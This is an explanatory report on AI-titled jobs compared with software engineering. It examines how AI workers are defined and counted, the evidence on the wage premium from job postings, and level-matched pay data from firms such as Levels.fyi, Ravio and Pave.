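# AI job titles compared with software engineering: pay, demand and automation risk

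## What counts as an AI job

An AI-titled job is one whose title names artificial intelligence or machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Machine learning engineer and AI engineer are typical examples. People who compare AI-titled jobs with ordinary software engineering jobs often claim that the AI-titled ones pay more, are in higher demand, and are less likely to be automated by AI.

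Claims about pay, demand and automation risk each need their own evidence. Pay has to be compared among people of similar seniority at similar employers, since one group can earn more on average only because its members are more senior or work at richer firms. Demand is measured by vacancies and hires, and a title that few people hold can grow very fast and still account for few jobs. Automation risk depends on which tasks a worker does and how much of that work an AI system could do.

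AI engineer topped the mid-2026 index of "hot" jobs from Pave, which sells pay-planning software to employers. But Pave's *What Is an AI Engineer and How Has the Role Changed?* (2026) reported that the median base salary (the middle salary, before bonuses and shares) of US AI engineers was close to that of software engineers at the same level of seniority.

All three claims also depend on who counts as having an AI job, and the highest estimate of how many people in the United States have one is more than fifty times the lowest.

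### What the jobs involve

Software engineers design, build and maintain programs. An engineer might spend a day changing the checkout code on a shop's website to accept a new payment method, writing tests for the change, reviewing a colleague's work and tracing a fault that customers reported.

Machine learning engineers build models, which are programs that have learned from data to make predictions, and put them into working software. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, defines the job similarly, from designing the algorithms to installing them. At a bank, an engineer might spend a day retraining the fraud-detection model on last month's card payments, checking whether it catches more fraud than the current version, and releasing it if it does.

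AI engineers mostly build products on models that someone else trained. This form of the job is recent and grew after companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let other firms' programs send requests to their language models. Pave cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that a person can succeed in the job without training a model. Employers usually ask for experience with language models and the programming language Python. For senior posts they often also ask for experience with retrieval systems, which look up relevant documents and pass them to the model. An AI engineer at an insurer might spend the day connecting a model to the policy documents so that customers can ask about their cover, testing it on a few hundred sample questions, and agreeing with the product manager what should happen when the documents don't contain an answer.

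AI research scientists develop new models and new ways of training them. They might spend a day launching several small training runs that differ in one setting, comparing the results, and deciding which idea to test in a larger, more expensive run.

Data scientists analyse data to answer an organisation's questions. *Data Scientists*, an entry in the US Labor Department's O*NET database of occupations, lists their typical tasks. At a phone company that is losing customers, these would include cleaning the raw records, choosing the variables for a model that predicts who will leave, comparing several models, charting the results and presenting them to management.

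Nearly all AI jobs share duties with one another. Data scientists and machine learning engineers both train models, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists*, a page in the US government's careers handbook, notes that data scientists with a strong coding background may build machine learning algorithms. Machine learning engineers and AI engineers both put models into products. Pave's *How Companies Structure AI/ML Engineer Roles* (2024) found that many organisations used those two titles interchangeably, and by 2026 Pave thought the AI engineer and software engineer roles were merging. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study of job vacancies, has a group called "AI Experts" whose common titles include data scientist, machine learning engineer and Python developer.

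"Machine learning engineer" is a fairly reliable label for AI development work, but "AI engineer" is less so. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted US online job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 by the duties they described. They counted a posting as AI development if the job needed specialist AI knowledge and contributed directly to building AI systems, including applications that run on existing models. This definition covered 94% of postings for machine learning engineers, 66% for general AI engineers and 52% for data scientists. Most of the postings it excluded described ordinary software work. One was for a machine learning engineer to build mapping applications from sensor data, and another was for a generative AI engineer to teach clients about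 AI development.

### Three ways of counting

The simplest method is to search job postings or staff records for titles containing words such as "AI" or "machine learning" and count the matches. This fits the three claims best because they are about titles, but the count depends on how employers name their jobs.

In Pave's December 2024 breakdown, 83% of the staff whom companies had placed in its AI and machine learning job family had "machine learning" or "ML" in their title. Only 3% had "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and the other 14% had something else, such as algorithm engineer. A search for "AI engineer" alone would have missed nearly all of them. Pave thought its total was too low because many companies still filed these people under software engineering. The share of companies in Pave's data with at least one AI engineer rose from 2.7% in January 2023 to 8.4% in January 2026,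 so a comparison over time can pick up a change in titles along with any change in the work.

In the same breakdown, Pave classed 83% of the job family as generalists, 10% as applied engineers, 4% as research staff and 3% as infrastructure staff. The pay packages worth millions reported in the news go to people in the research group.

A second method counts every posting that asks for at least one AI skill, such as machine learning or prompt writing, whatever the job title. Stanford's AI institute, the OECD and other bodies use it, usually with a skills list from Lightcast, a company that collects postings and sells labour-market data. The method picks up new tools almost as soon as employers ask for them. But as CSET pointed out in April 2026, a single listed skill is enough for a posting to count, so a marketing job that asks for experience with chatbots can count the same as a job training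 them. The totals also shift with fashions in job postings. A pay premium measured this way is evidence about the skill, in any job that asks for it, and only indirectly about jobs with AI in the title.

The third method uses occupation codes, the categories that official statistics use to classify jobs. The analyst picks the codes that seem relevant and counts everyone in them. Codes change slowly, so trends are easy to follow, and they link to official data on wages, education and location. But the codes are coarse, so a count that includes the code for software developers also includes the many who never work on AI, and it misses people who build AI systems but are classified under a code the analyst didn't pick.

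The number of AI workers depends heavily on the definition. CSET's older method, based on occupations, gives nearly 28 million in the United States. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that about 519,000 people, or 0.3% of employment, developed AI systems in March 2026. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on job postings labelled partly by experts and partly by automatic rules. They ran it on 484.6 million postings to find the share of each occupation's postings that were for AI development. Then they multiplied that share by the number of people employed in the occupation and added up the results.

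This estimate is less certain than it looks. It depends on the mix of jobs on offer matching the mix of jobs people already hold, which nobody has tested directly for AI work. In a fast-growing field, new vacancies may well lean further towards AI than existing jobs do, which would push the estimate up. The classifier was also tested on only 108 postings. It matched the human labels on about 92% of them, and roughly one in seven of the postings it marked as AI development were mislabelled. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between this estimate and 28 million. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of an AI job.

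### Where official statistics put these jobs

US federal agencies that publish occupational data have to use the Standard Occupational Classification. Its current version, from 2018, has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The classification has no separate occupation for machine learning engineers or AI engineers.

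Three existing occupations come closest to AI jobs. O*NET's definition of data scientists (code 15-2051) includes applying machine learning to large datasets. Computer and information research scientists (15-1221) do fundamental work in computing, and O*NET's *How do they match* page lists "Machine Learning Research Scientist" among that occupation's alternative titles. Software developers design computer applications, as many AI engineers do. Under these definitions, an engineer who mainly trains models on company data looks like a data scientist, and one who mainly builds applications looks like a software developer, even if both have the same job title.

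This makes official figures a poor test of the claim about pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay in May 2024 was $112,590 for data scientists, $140,910 for computer and information research scientists, and $131,450 for software developers, a group that also includes testers. By these figures, AI jobs pay 14% less than software development if data scientists are the AI occupation and 7% more if research scientists are, and neither comparison covers machine learning engineers.

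Head counts have the same problem. The careers publisher Vault found no Labor Department data on AI specialists, so it used the occupation code for research scientists, which covered about 35,210 people in May 2023. The problem also affects comparisons of automation risk, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) uses occupation codes too, grouping occupations by how much AI could affect their tasks.

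Some jobs outside AI also lack their own code in government occupational data. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* gives the example of biomechatronics technicians, who maintain the automated equipment in drug factories and are counted among mechanics and engineers. Brookings also describes jobs whose titles stay the same while the work changes. An electrician at a home-battery company needs skills that the official description of electricians hardly covers, and the same may be true of a software engineer whose employer now expects AI features in every product.

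Federal agencies are revising the classification for 2028, but there is no sign yet of an AI category. In June 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (2024), the White House office responsible for the classification, asked the public what should change. It invited proposals for new occupations in general and singled out care workers and public safety telecommunicators, who answer emergency calls. A committee of federal agencies then began reviewing the comments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final structure for 2027 and its adoption by agencies from 2028, but gives no date for the notice that will contain the committee's recommendations. Even if AI engineers get a code, official pay data for them are some years away.

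### Four kinds of data

Most of the evidence on AI-titled jobs comes from official surveys, payroll records, workers' own reports of their pay, or job postings. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reviews the US sources and their gaps. No single source covers everything needed to assess the three claims about pay, demand and automation risk.

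Official surveys have the widest coverage. The main survey of pay by occupation collects data from employers once a year and leaves out independent contractors. Its biggest weakness for this subject is that it reports by occupation code, so it cannot separate machine learning engineers from other people in the same category. The results also take about six months to appear, which is a long time in this field.

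Payroll records show what employers actually paid. US employers send wage records to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau uses them to follow workers from one job to the next. Most of these records name the industry but not the occupation, though a growing number of states now collect job titles. Private payroll data such as Pave's include titles and levels, but they cover only the companies that share their data, and each company decides whether to call someone an AI engineer or a software engineer.

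Workers report their own pay in household surveys and on salary websites. The websites are often the only public source that gives a person's title, employer and level together, and they usually count bonuses and shares as well as salary. But people choose whether to post, and those who do may earn more, or work for better-known firms, than those who don't. Some will also misremember their pay or round it up.

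Postings are the most plentiful source and the quickest to reflect change, and they give the exact title and skills the employer asked for. But a posting doesn't always lead to a hire. Some employers advertise jobs they never intend to fill, and these "ghost jobs" made up between 18% and 22% of online listings in one 2024 analysis that Beech cites. Other jobs go to people the employer already knows and never appear online. The salary range in a posting may differ from what the new hire gets, and the listed skills may be copied from a template or included to make the employer look up to date. CSET adds that the companies selling postings data seldom disclose how they sort the postings. Lightcast's *List of changes in LOT v7* shows that it groups machine learning engineers, deep learning engineers and generative AI engineers under "Artificial Intelligence Engineer", so its figures for AI engineers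 can include many people with other job titles.

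## The pay premium for AI skills in job adverts

The best-known evidence that AI work pays better comes from job postings. The consulting firm PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* puts the wage premium for AI skills at 62%. Economists who used postings from the same supplier, Lightcast, estimated premiums of about 30%, 8% and 4%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate compared the AI postings with.

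These studies sort job postings by skill rather than title, so none of them compares AI-titled jobs with software engineering jobs. Their results apply to AI engineers only to the extent that the postings that don't ask for AI skills resemble those for software engineers.

### From postings to a percentage

Researchers begin with the postings that state a salary. They mark each one 1 if it asks for at least one AI skill and 0 if it asks for none. Then they fit a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in one quantity goes with each of several others. In its simplest form:

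log(pay) = a + b × AI + controls + error

AI is 1 for an AI posting and 0 for any other, and a is a constant. The controls are other facts about the posting, such as its industry, and the error is the part of log pay that the other terms don't explain. The pay premium is b, the gap in log pay between AI postings and other postings with the same controls. Economists use logarithms because pay gaps tend to be proportional. In logs, the gap between $50,000 and $55,000 is the same size as the gap between $150,000 and $165,000, because both are 10%.

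A coefficient of b corresponds to a premium of exp(b) − 1, where exp is the exponential function, which reverses the logarithm. People often skip this conversion when b is small, because a coefficient of 0.05 gives a premium of 5.1%. A coefficient of 0.30 gives 35%, so skipping the conversion would understate the premium by five percentage points.

Each control removes one possible explanation for the pay gap. Software companies pay most of their staff well and also post many AI jobs, so a control for industry compares AI postings only with others in the same industry. Controls for education and experience account for differences in degree requirements and seniority. A control for occupation removes pay differences between jobs such as engineer and clerk, but only as finely as the occupation codes distinguish them. A control for employer accounts for the possibility that high-paying companies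 ask for AI skills more often.

Job title is the strictest control. It limits the comparison to postings with the same title, so software engineer postings that ask for AI skills are compared only with software engineer postings that don't. This gives a good estimate of how much the skill adds to pay within a title, but it removes any pay gap between titles, so it is too strict for comparing AI engineers with software engineers.

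Adding controls doesn't always improve an estimate of the pay premium. If someone learns machine learning and moves from a small agency to a richer company, they earn more, but a control for employer leaves that gain out.

### How the mix of jobs inflates a premium

Suppose every AI posting is for an engineer at $150,000, and the 100 other postings include 20 for engineers at $140,000 and 80 for clerks at $50,000. The other postings average $68,000, so the AI postings appear to pay 121% more. They pay only 7% more than the other engineering postings. The rest of the 121% is a composition effect, a gap that exists only because the two groups contain different kinds of jobs.

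A regression fixes this only if it includes the right control. With no controls, it gives a premium of 144%, which is even higher because averaging logarithms gives less weight to the few high salaries in the other group. Controlling for industry changes nothing if the engineers and clerks all work for banks. Controlling for occupation reduces the premium to 7%.

Real postings have a similar imbalance. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, looked at the skills US employers had begun asking for since 2010. Many of the new skills in managers' jobs involved AI, but hardly any of those in elementary occupations, the lowest-skilled group, did.

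### PwC's 62%

PwC analysed more than a billion job postings from 27 countries and territories. Its 2026 report put the pay premium for AI skills at 62%, up from 57% in the previous year's report. In technology, media and telecoms, the premium was 84%.

In the main text, PwC says it compared salaries for roles that require AI skills with those for "comparable roles that do not require AI skills", which suggests a comparison such as engineers with and without AI skills. But in the note to its chart, PwC describes splitting the postings in each sector into AI and non-AI jobs and measuring the pay difference between the two groups. It mentions no control for occupation or seniority. If the note is a full account of the method, the 62% has the same weakness as the 121% in the example.

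The results by sector fit that reading. The premium was 118% in consumer markets and 16% in government. Consumer companies probably advertise many jobs in shops and warehouses, so their AI specialists' pay stands out more than it would in a government department full of professionals. Fixed public-sector pay scales may also contribute to the gap. A warehouse worker who retrained as an AI engineer might well see their pay double, but most of the rise would come from becoming an engineer.

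The 84% figure comes from the sector closest to software engineering, but that sector also includes media and telecoms companies. Their non-AI postings presumably include sales, support and installation jobs as well as engineering ones.

PwC's published method doesn't settle the question. The report refers readers to a methodology appendix for its list of AI skills, but the appendix includes neither the list nor the method for calculating the wage premium. It does give the number of postings from each country and explain several other calculations.

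The premium can also change a lot in a year. PwC UK's *2026 AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) put the British premium at 34.2% in 2025, up from 11% the year before. The rise probably reflects a change in the mix of jobs asking for AI skills, or in the mix of postings that state a salary, rather than employers tripling the premium they pay for the same skills. Only 2.2% of UK jobs asked for AI skills, so a modest change in that group could shift the average.

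### About 30% after some controls

Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, randomly sampled about ten million US job postings from 2018 to 2025 and counted a posting as AI-related if it asked for at least one of 279 AI skills on Lightcast's list. About 36% of the postings stated a salary, which left some 3.5 million for the pay regressions, 45,000 of them AI-related. With controls for industry, education, experience, state and time, the pay premium for AI-related postings rose steadily after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached almost 30% by the end of 2025.

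The "almost 30%" appears to be an unconverted coefficient. Their chart shows a value approaching 0.3, which converts to a premium of nearly 35%.

These controls go further than PwC's, but they leave out occupation, employer and title, so the regression can still compare an AI engineer at a bank with the bank's clerks. The controls for education and experience should separate many of these jobs, but 46% of the postings in the full sample listed no education requirement and 55% listed no experience requirement. Because the regression treats "none listed" as a separate category, postings for a senior engineer and a clerk can match on both controls if neither lists a requirement.

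Among postings that didn't offer remote work, AI postings paid about 34% more than others, compared with about 16% more among those that did. Castaneda and colleagues interpret this as employers offering remote work in place of some of the extra pay. Another explanation is that jobs people can do from home are mostly office jobs, often well-paid ones, so remote AI postings are compared with fewer low-paid jobs. Either could produce the smaller premium, and their data can't separate the two.

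They raise a similar possibility about small and medium-sized companies, where the premium rose most after 2022. An AI job may differ more from a small company's usual vacancies than from a large company's, which could explain part of the rise.

Estimates for the UK vary just as much, from about 9% to 34%. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) reports a premium of 23% from more than ten million UK postings, compared with about 13% for a master's degree and 8% for a bachelor's. Castaneda and colleagues credit the 23% to an earlier paper by Bone, Stephany and a co-author, so it is not independent support for the US result. They also cite Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues, who found a premium of only about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in the UK.

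### Premiums within the same employer or title

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) is the usual benchmark for comparing postings within the same company or job title. It covers US postings from 2010 to 2019. Postings that listed AI skills offered 11% more than others from the same company, and 5% more than others with the same title. The postings predate ChatGPT, so the AI skills they listed had little to do with today's language models.

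Koll and colleagues offer a more recent test, with 53 million US postings from 2020 to 2024. They studied new skills, meaning those that employers hardly ever asked for in 2010 and 2011. For new skills of every kind, they added controls one step at a time:

- With controls for occupation, industry, county and year, postings that asked for a new skill paid 6.5% more.
- A control for employer cut this to 4.3%, which suggests that companies with higher pay are also more likely to ask for new skills.
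- Comparing postings within the same combination of occupation, industry, county and year, while still controlling for the employer in that year, cut it to 2.4%.

All these estimates also control for the number of skills in the posting. Otherwise, a pay premium that seems to come from the new skill could come from the job asking for more skills overall.

They then separated AI skills from other skills, and skills for building AI tools from skills for using them. The table gives their results as percentages. Both columns control for employer.

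| New skill in the posting | Separate controls for occupation and county | Within the same occupation, industry and county |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI skill | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Skill for building AI tools | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Skill for using AI tools | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Non-AI skill | 2.8% | 1.6% |

Skills for building AI tools, which are the most relevant to AI engineers and machine learning engineers, earn the highest premium even in the strictest comparison. Skills for using AI tools add very little in that comparison, no more than other new skills. A software engineer whose employer adds "experience with AI assistants" to the job description is unlikely to earn much more for it.

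The estimates exclude AI skills that employers were already asking for in 2010, because those don't count as new. The researchers used ChatGPT to help sort the skills, and their AI group is broad enough to include many data-analysis and cloud-computing skills. The premiums are averages over all occupations, so the premium among software developers alone could be higher or lower.

The same study also looked at new job titles in general, not AI titles specifically. Postings with a new title but no new skill paid 0.3% less than similar postings with neither. Postings with a new skill under an old title paid 2.2% more, and those with both paid 3.6% more. This suggests that changing a job's title does not raise its pay unless the skills change too.

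*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper that all three of these researchers worked on, reports similar results for new skills in general. It puts the pay gain at 3% to 3.4% in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### Pay that postings leave out

All of these estimates depend on employers stating a salary, and until recently most US employers didn't. According to *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, published in 2023, only 14% of US postings mentioned pay. Most of those gave a range, with an average width of 28% of the midpoint, or roughly $120,000 to $160,000 for a job with a midpoint of $140,000. Koll and colleagues used the midpoint of each range as the salary. When they included only postings that gave a single figure, the premium for new skills fell from 2.4% to 1.4%.

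The data gaps are worst for well-paid jobs, which include most engineering jobs. The 2023 paper found that advertised pay in high-wage occupations was 20% below the official figures, and that high-paying companies gave more pay ranges and wider ones. If the best-paying AI employers are also the most secretive, postings will understate what AI engineers earn. If the best-paying employers of ordinary software engineers are equally secretive, the two errors could roughly cancel out.

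Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the share of US postings with salary information had more than tripled since 2018. Ten states, the District of Columbia and some local governments now have pay-transparency laws, which broadly require employers to advertise expected pay ranges. The recent data are better as a result, but harder to compare with earlier data, because early samples lean towards employers who chose to publish their pay and later ones include many who had to. Some of the rise in the AI premium since 2022 may come from that change.

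Some evidence supports using advertised pay to measure the premium. In the sample that Castaneda and colleagues used, AI postings stated pay about as often as others (35.2% against 35.6%). Koll and colleagues cite research showing that advertised pay closely follows what new hires earn in an official household survey, by state, industry and occupation. But that research checks averages for whole occupations, so it can't confirm a gap of a few percent between two kinds of engineer within one occupation.

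Job adverts also tend to list only salary. Shares and bonuses can be a large part of an engineer's pay at a big technology company, so two jobs with the same advertised salary may pay very different amounts.

### Differences between workers

Job adverts don't describe the people who get the jobs. An employer that asks for machine learning skills may also hold harder interviews or favour applicants from well-known companies without saying so in the advert. Employers would then be paying part of the premium for stronger candidates in general, and an average software engineer who took a machine learning course wouldn't necessarily get that part.

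The ideal test of the pay premium would offer employers the same person with and without the AI skill. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) comes close to this for hiring, though not for pay. It used computer-generated CVs that differed only in how they presented AI skills. Some listed none, some listed skills the candidate claimed to have, and others listed skills certified by a company, a professional body or a university. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points. Recruiters valued the skills most for technical jobs, and software engineers with an online AI certificate had up to a 72% chance of an interview.

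Since the researchers controlled what was on each CV, differences between real candidates can't explain this result. Listing AI skills on a CV helps people get interviews, including for software engineering jobs, but the experiment doesn't show how much more they would earn once hired. Recruiters may also treat AI skills as a sign that someone is keen or up to date, and that advantage would shrink as more people list them.

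### What this means for AI engineers

The premium for AI skills is about 4% to 6% in estimates that compare similar jobs, which are the most relevant here. On a software engineering job that pays $140,000, that's an extra $5,600 to $8,400 a year. PwC's 62% premium would add $86,800 to the same salary, but the postings data don't support expecting an increase that large.

Even the lower range is a guess at the pay premium for AI job titles. AI engineers could earn more than it suggests if the title goes with harder work or better-paying companies, or they could earn the same as software engineers with the same skills. To find out, we'd need to compare the pay, including shares and bonuses, of people with each title at the same level and employer.

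## Pay by title at the same level and employer

Three pay-data companies come close to comparing AI engineers and software engineers on equal terms, and their estimates of the 2026 pay gap range from almost zero to 29%. The estimates differ mainly because the companies define pay differently and their samples cover different kinds of employer.

All three compare people at the same level. Every company has its own grades, so a pay-data company first has to match them to a common scale. Matching levels matters a lot for engineers because a senior engineer can easily earn twice as much as a new graduate with the same title.

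### AI engineers against software engineers

Levels.fyi, a website where workers post their own pay, reports the largest gap. At the grade it calls L3, machine learning and AI engineers in the United States earned 1.34 times as much as their non-AI peers in late 2024, and 1.29 times as much in mid-2026. These figures compare total compensation (base salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares). Levels.fyi left out the title "AI Engineer" because it had too little data, so the figures mostly describe machine learning engineers and similar specialists.

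Ravio's *The AI compensation and talent trends shaping the job market in 2026* found smaller gaps, mostly among European technology companies. Its salary data come directly from employers' staff systems rather than from workers' own reports, and cover more than 618,000 employees at over 1,800 companies. In the UK, the median salary for a mid-level AI or machine learning engineer was £77,700, which was 5% (about £3,700 a year) more than for a software engineer at the same level.

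Ravio's gap depends a lot on the level:

| Non-managers | AI engineers earn | Managers | AI engineers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, entry | 16.0% more | M1, supervisor | 6.8% more |
| P2, developing | 7.6% more | M2, manager | 0.1% less |
| P3, established | 5.0% more | M3, senior manager | 0.7% less |
| P4, advanced | 10.0% more | M4, director | 0.4% more |
| P5, specialist | 14.2% more | M5, senior director | 4.8% less |
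| P6, expert | 16.2% more | – | – |

Ravio thinks companies are paying extra for exceptional engineers who build things themselves, not for their managers. It suggests the supervisor level is an exception because many supervisors lead tiny teams and still write code.

The 16% gap at entry level is harder to explain, since new graduates have had little time to stand out. New AI engineers may be more likely to have a master's degree or a doctorate, which a comparison by level wouldn't pick up. Ravio doesn't say how many AI engineers each percentage is based on, and there can't be many at the expert level, so the figures for the highest grades could change a lot from year to year.

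Pave found hardly any gap in US base salaries in May 2026. It didn't publish the gap for each level, so a premium could exist at the top levels without showing up in its summary.

Pave's earlier data, in *How Expensive is AI Talent?* (2024), did show a gap between machine learning engineers and general software engineers at US companies that had raised $200 million to $500 million from investors. At senior level, median pay was $210,000 for machine learning engineers and $196,000 for software engineers, a gap of 7%. The gap was about the same at staff level, one level up. The sample included 51 to 100 machine learning engineers at senior level and only 11 to 30 at staff level, compared with more than 1,000 software engineers at each level.

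| Source | Country | Who is in the AI group | Level | Pay measure | Gap with software engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels.fyi, mid-2026 | United States | Machine learning and AI engineers who posted their pay, without the title "AI Engineer" | L3 | Total compensation | 29% more |
| Ravio, 2026 | Mostly Europe | AI and machine learning engineers at technology companies | P1 to P6 | Salary | 5% to 16% more |
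| Ravio, 2026 | Mostly Europe | The same titles in management | M1 to M5 | Salary | 4.8% less to 6.8% more |
| Pave, May 2026 | United States | AI engineers at companies that share data with Pave | Equivalent levels | Base salary | Close to zero |
| Pave, March 2024 | United States | Machine learning engineers at well-funded private companies | Senior and staff | Salary | 7% to 8% more |

### Why the figures disagree

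Much of the difference between Pave's and Levels.fyi's figures could come from shares. For example, an AI engineer and a software engineer might both have a base salary of $180,000, but the AI engineer might also receive $130,000 a year in shares and the software engineer $60,000. Their base salaries would be equal, as in Pave's data, but the AI engineer's total compensation would be $310,000 against $240,000, or 29% more, as in Levels.fyi's data.

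There is some evidence that employers use shares to attract AI engineers. Among startups worth $1 million to $10 million that use Carta to manage share ownership, the median share grant for a new AI or machine learning engineer rose by 59% between January 2024 and February 2026, according to *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups* (Dowd and Neville, 2026). Salaries rose too, but by less. Small startups can't match large companies on salary, so shares are the main thing they have to offer.

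However, Dowd and Neville point out that the average grant to startup employees of all kinds had fallen by nearly half between late 2022 and late 2023, so part of the rise is a recovery. Startups also hire fewer people than they used to but set aside about as much of the company for staff, so each new employee can get a bigger share. Dowd and Neville don't compare AI engineers' grants with software engineers'.

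Ravio's evidence on shares is weaker still. It surveyed 142 people who manage pay and hiring, and asked those whose companies paid more for AI skills how they did it. The most common answer was a higher base salary than for the closest comparable job (42%), and only 3% said a larger share grant. If US employers did the same, most of the premium would be in base salary, and shares couldn't explain the gap between Pave and Levels.fyi. But Ravio also quotes an investor who says candidates are negotiating hard for large share packages, so individual deals may include more shares than company policy suggests.

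Pave's 2024 figure was for machine learning engineers, and its 2026 figure was for AI engineers. Pave says the premium for AI engineers has narrowed from a few years ago, when their salaries weren't close to software engineers'. That is probably true, but the drop from 7% to about zero doesn't measure how much it narrowed, because the two figures cover different jobs at different kinds of company. Machine learning engineers' skill in training models may also still be scarcer than AI engineers' skills.

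Levels.fyi's gap also shrank, from 34% to 29% in a year and a half. Both of its figures are for the same level and use the same pay measure, so they are better evidence of a decline than Pave's two figures. Pave thinks the premium is falling because employers increasingly expect every engineer to be able to work with AI. Ravio quotes a pay consultant, Jenny Packer, who says pay for skills in sudden demand almost always spikes and then settles.

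Comparing people at the same level can also hide a premium. A company can pay an AI engineer more within its pay scale by hiring them one level above a software engineer with the same experience. None of the three companies measures how often this happens.

Finally, many employers pay no premium, so the result depends on which employers are in the sample. In Ravio's survey, 57% of companies said they applied their standard pay bands to every role, and 27% said they paid extra for AI and machine learning engineers. Among late-stage startups, which are large private companies that have raised several rounds of investment, 46% paid extra, compared with 18% of companies listed on a stock exchange. Ravio describes the 27% as more than four times the figure for the next most common skill, but its results also show that 12% of companies paid extra for software engineers who don't work on AI. Companies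 were therefore about twice as likely to pay extra for AI engineers as for other software engineers, and some software engineers in the comparison group also receive a premium.

### How much comes from the employer

An AI engineer may earn more than a software engineer because of the job or the company. Suppose one company pays every engineer at a given level $400,000 and another pays every engineer at that level $200,000, whatever their title. If 60% of AI engineers and 25% of software engineers work at the first company, AI engineers earn $320,000 on average and software engineers earn $250,000. That is a 28% gap, although neither company pays more for an AI title.

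Most of the 29% pay gap in the Levels.fyi data seems to come from AI engineers working at better-paying companies. When Levels.fyi compared people within Google, Meta and Nvidia, machine learning and AI engineers earned only a low to mid single-digit percentage more than their colleagues. If that gap were 5% at every employer, differences between employers would account for the remaining gap of about 23% (1.29 divided by 1.05). These three companies are among the richest employers of software engineers, though, and the gap could be larger at a bank or a retailer, where an AI specialist's work differs more from what other engineers do.

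MobiusEngine's *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* has a larger sample, though it doesn't compare AI engineers with software engineers. It used 7,492 US job adverts that stated a salary. The company, a job search service, collected them from employers' own career sites between 25 September and 29 October 2026, and took the midpoint of each advertised range as the salary. The median was $205,000 for machine learning engineers and $170,500 for a group of newer titles (AI engineer, AI agent engineer and forward deployed engineer). Forward deployed engineers adapt a company's product for particular customers.

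The choice of title makes no difference to pay on average. Machine learning engineers seem to earn 20% more than people with the newer titles because the employers that advertise for machine learning engineers tend to pay more. MobiusEngine looked at the 147 employers that advertised both kinds of title, and the newer titles paid more at 62, less at 62 and presumably the same at the other 23.

MobiusEngine compared the $170,500 with the median US software developer's pay of $135,980 in official data, and reported a difference of $34,520. It didn't collect software engineer adverts, so the comparison doesn't show whether an employer pays an AI engineer more than a software engineer.

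That comparison has the same flaw as comparing AI engineers with everyone else. The official figure covers all software developers in the country, while the adverts come from employers that were hiring for AI jobs and published pay, either by choice or because they had to. MobiusEngine warns that advertised pay is not the same as what workers earn. A fair comparison would use software engineer adverts from the same employers.

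Ordinary software engineers can earn much more than the official median at some types of company. According to Levels.fyi figures reported by Fortune (2026), the median base salary offered to software engineers at venture-backed startups was $200,000, up 25% since 2022. That is higher than the median advertised salary for MobiusEngine's newer AI titles. The two samples are too different to show that software engineers earn more, but they do show how much more the employer can affect pay than the title does.

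MobiusEngine compared AI titles with data jobs at the same employer. Of the 466 employers that advertised both, 331 offered more for the newer AI titles than for data scientists, data engineers and data analysts, and the typical gap was 20%. The gap also held at every level of experience. For jobs requiring two to five years, the advertised pay was $147,000 for AI titles and $110,000 for data jobs. Differences between employers therefore can't explain the gap, and neither can experience alone. But the data group includes many analysts, whose work is less technical and whose median advertised pay was $99,650, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in the work.

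Ravio measured the employer effect by comparing employees in the same role, at the same level and in the same country. Those at companies whose main product relies on AI earned 9.7% more than those elsewhere. The difference was 10.2% for engineers, 11.0% for marketing staff and 10.0% for human resources staff. The marketing and human resources staff don't build AI, so AI skill can't be the main reason for their extra pay. It seems more likely that companies with plenty of investors' money pay everyone well, or that fast-growing companies pay more to fill jobs quickly.

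The premium was larger at late-stage AI companies (17.4%) than at younger, growth-stage ones (9.6%). A marketing manager who moves from an ordinary software company to a large AI startup could easily gain more than a software engineer who becomes an AI engineer without changing employer.

Ravio doesn't publish the shares of AI engineers and software engineers who work at AI companies, so a rough estimate of how much employers contribute to the pay gap has to use invented shares. If 60% of AI engineers and 20% of software engineers worked at AI companies, and these companies paid engineers 10.2% more, AI engineers' average pay would be about 4% higher. That would account for most of the 5% gap at mid-level, but not the 16% gaps at entry and expert level. Even if every AI engineer and no software engineer worked at an AI company, this would create a gap of only about 10%, unless the AI engineers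 were concentrated at the late-stage companies. This suggests that some of the premium at entry and expert level comes from the job itself.

Dowd and Neville used Carta's figures to compare pay for AI and machine learning engineers at startups worth more than $500 million. Among the best-paid engineers (between the 80th and 95th percentiles), startups that built their business around AI, which they call AI-native, paid $320,000 in salary and granted 0.146% of the company in shares. The other startups paid $285,000 and granted 0.1%. But at the median, the other startups paid slightly more.

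For the best-paid engineers, the difference in shares is worth more than the difference in salary. In a company worth $500 million, the AI-native startup's 0.146% grant is worth $730,000, while a 0.1% grant is worth $500,000. If the employee receives the shares over four years, as is common, the AI-native startup's grant is worth about $57,500 more a year, on top of $35,000 more in salary. Either grant could be worth nothing if the company fails.

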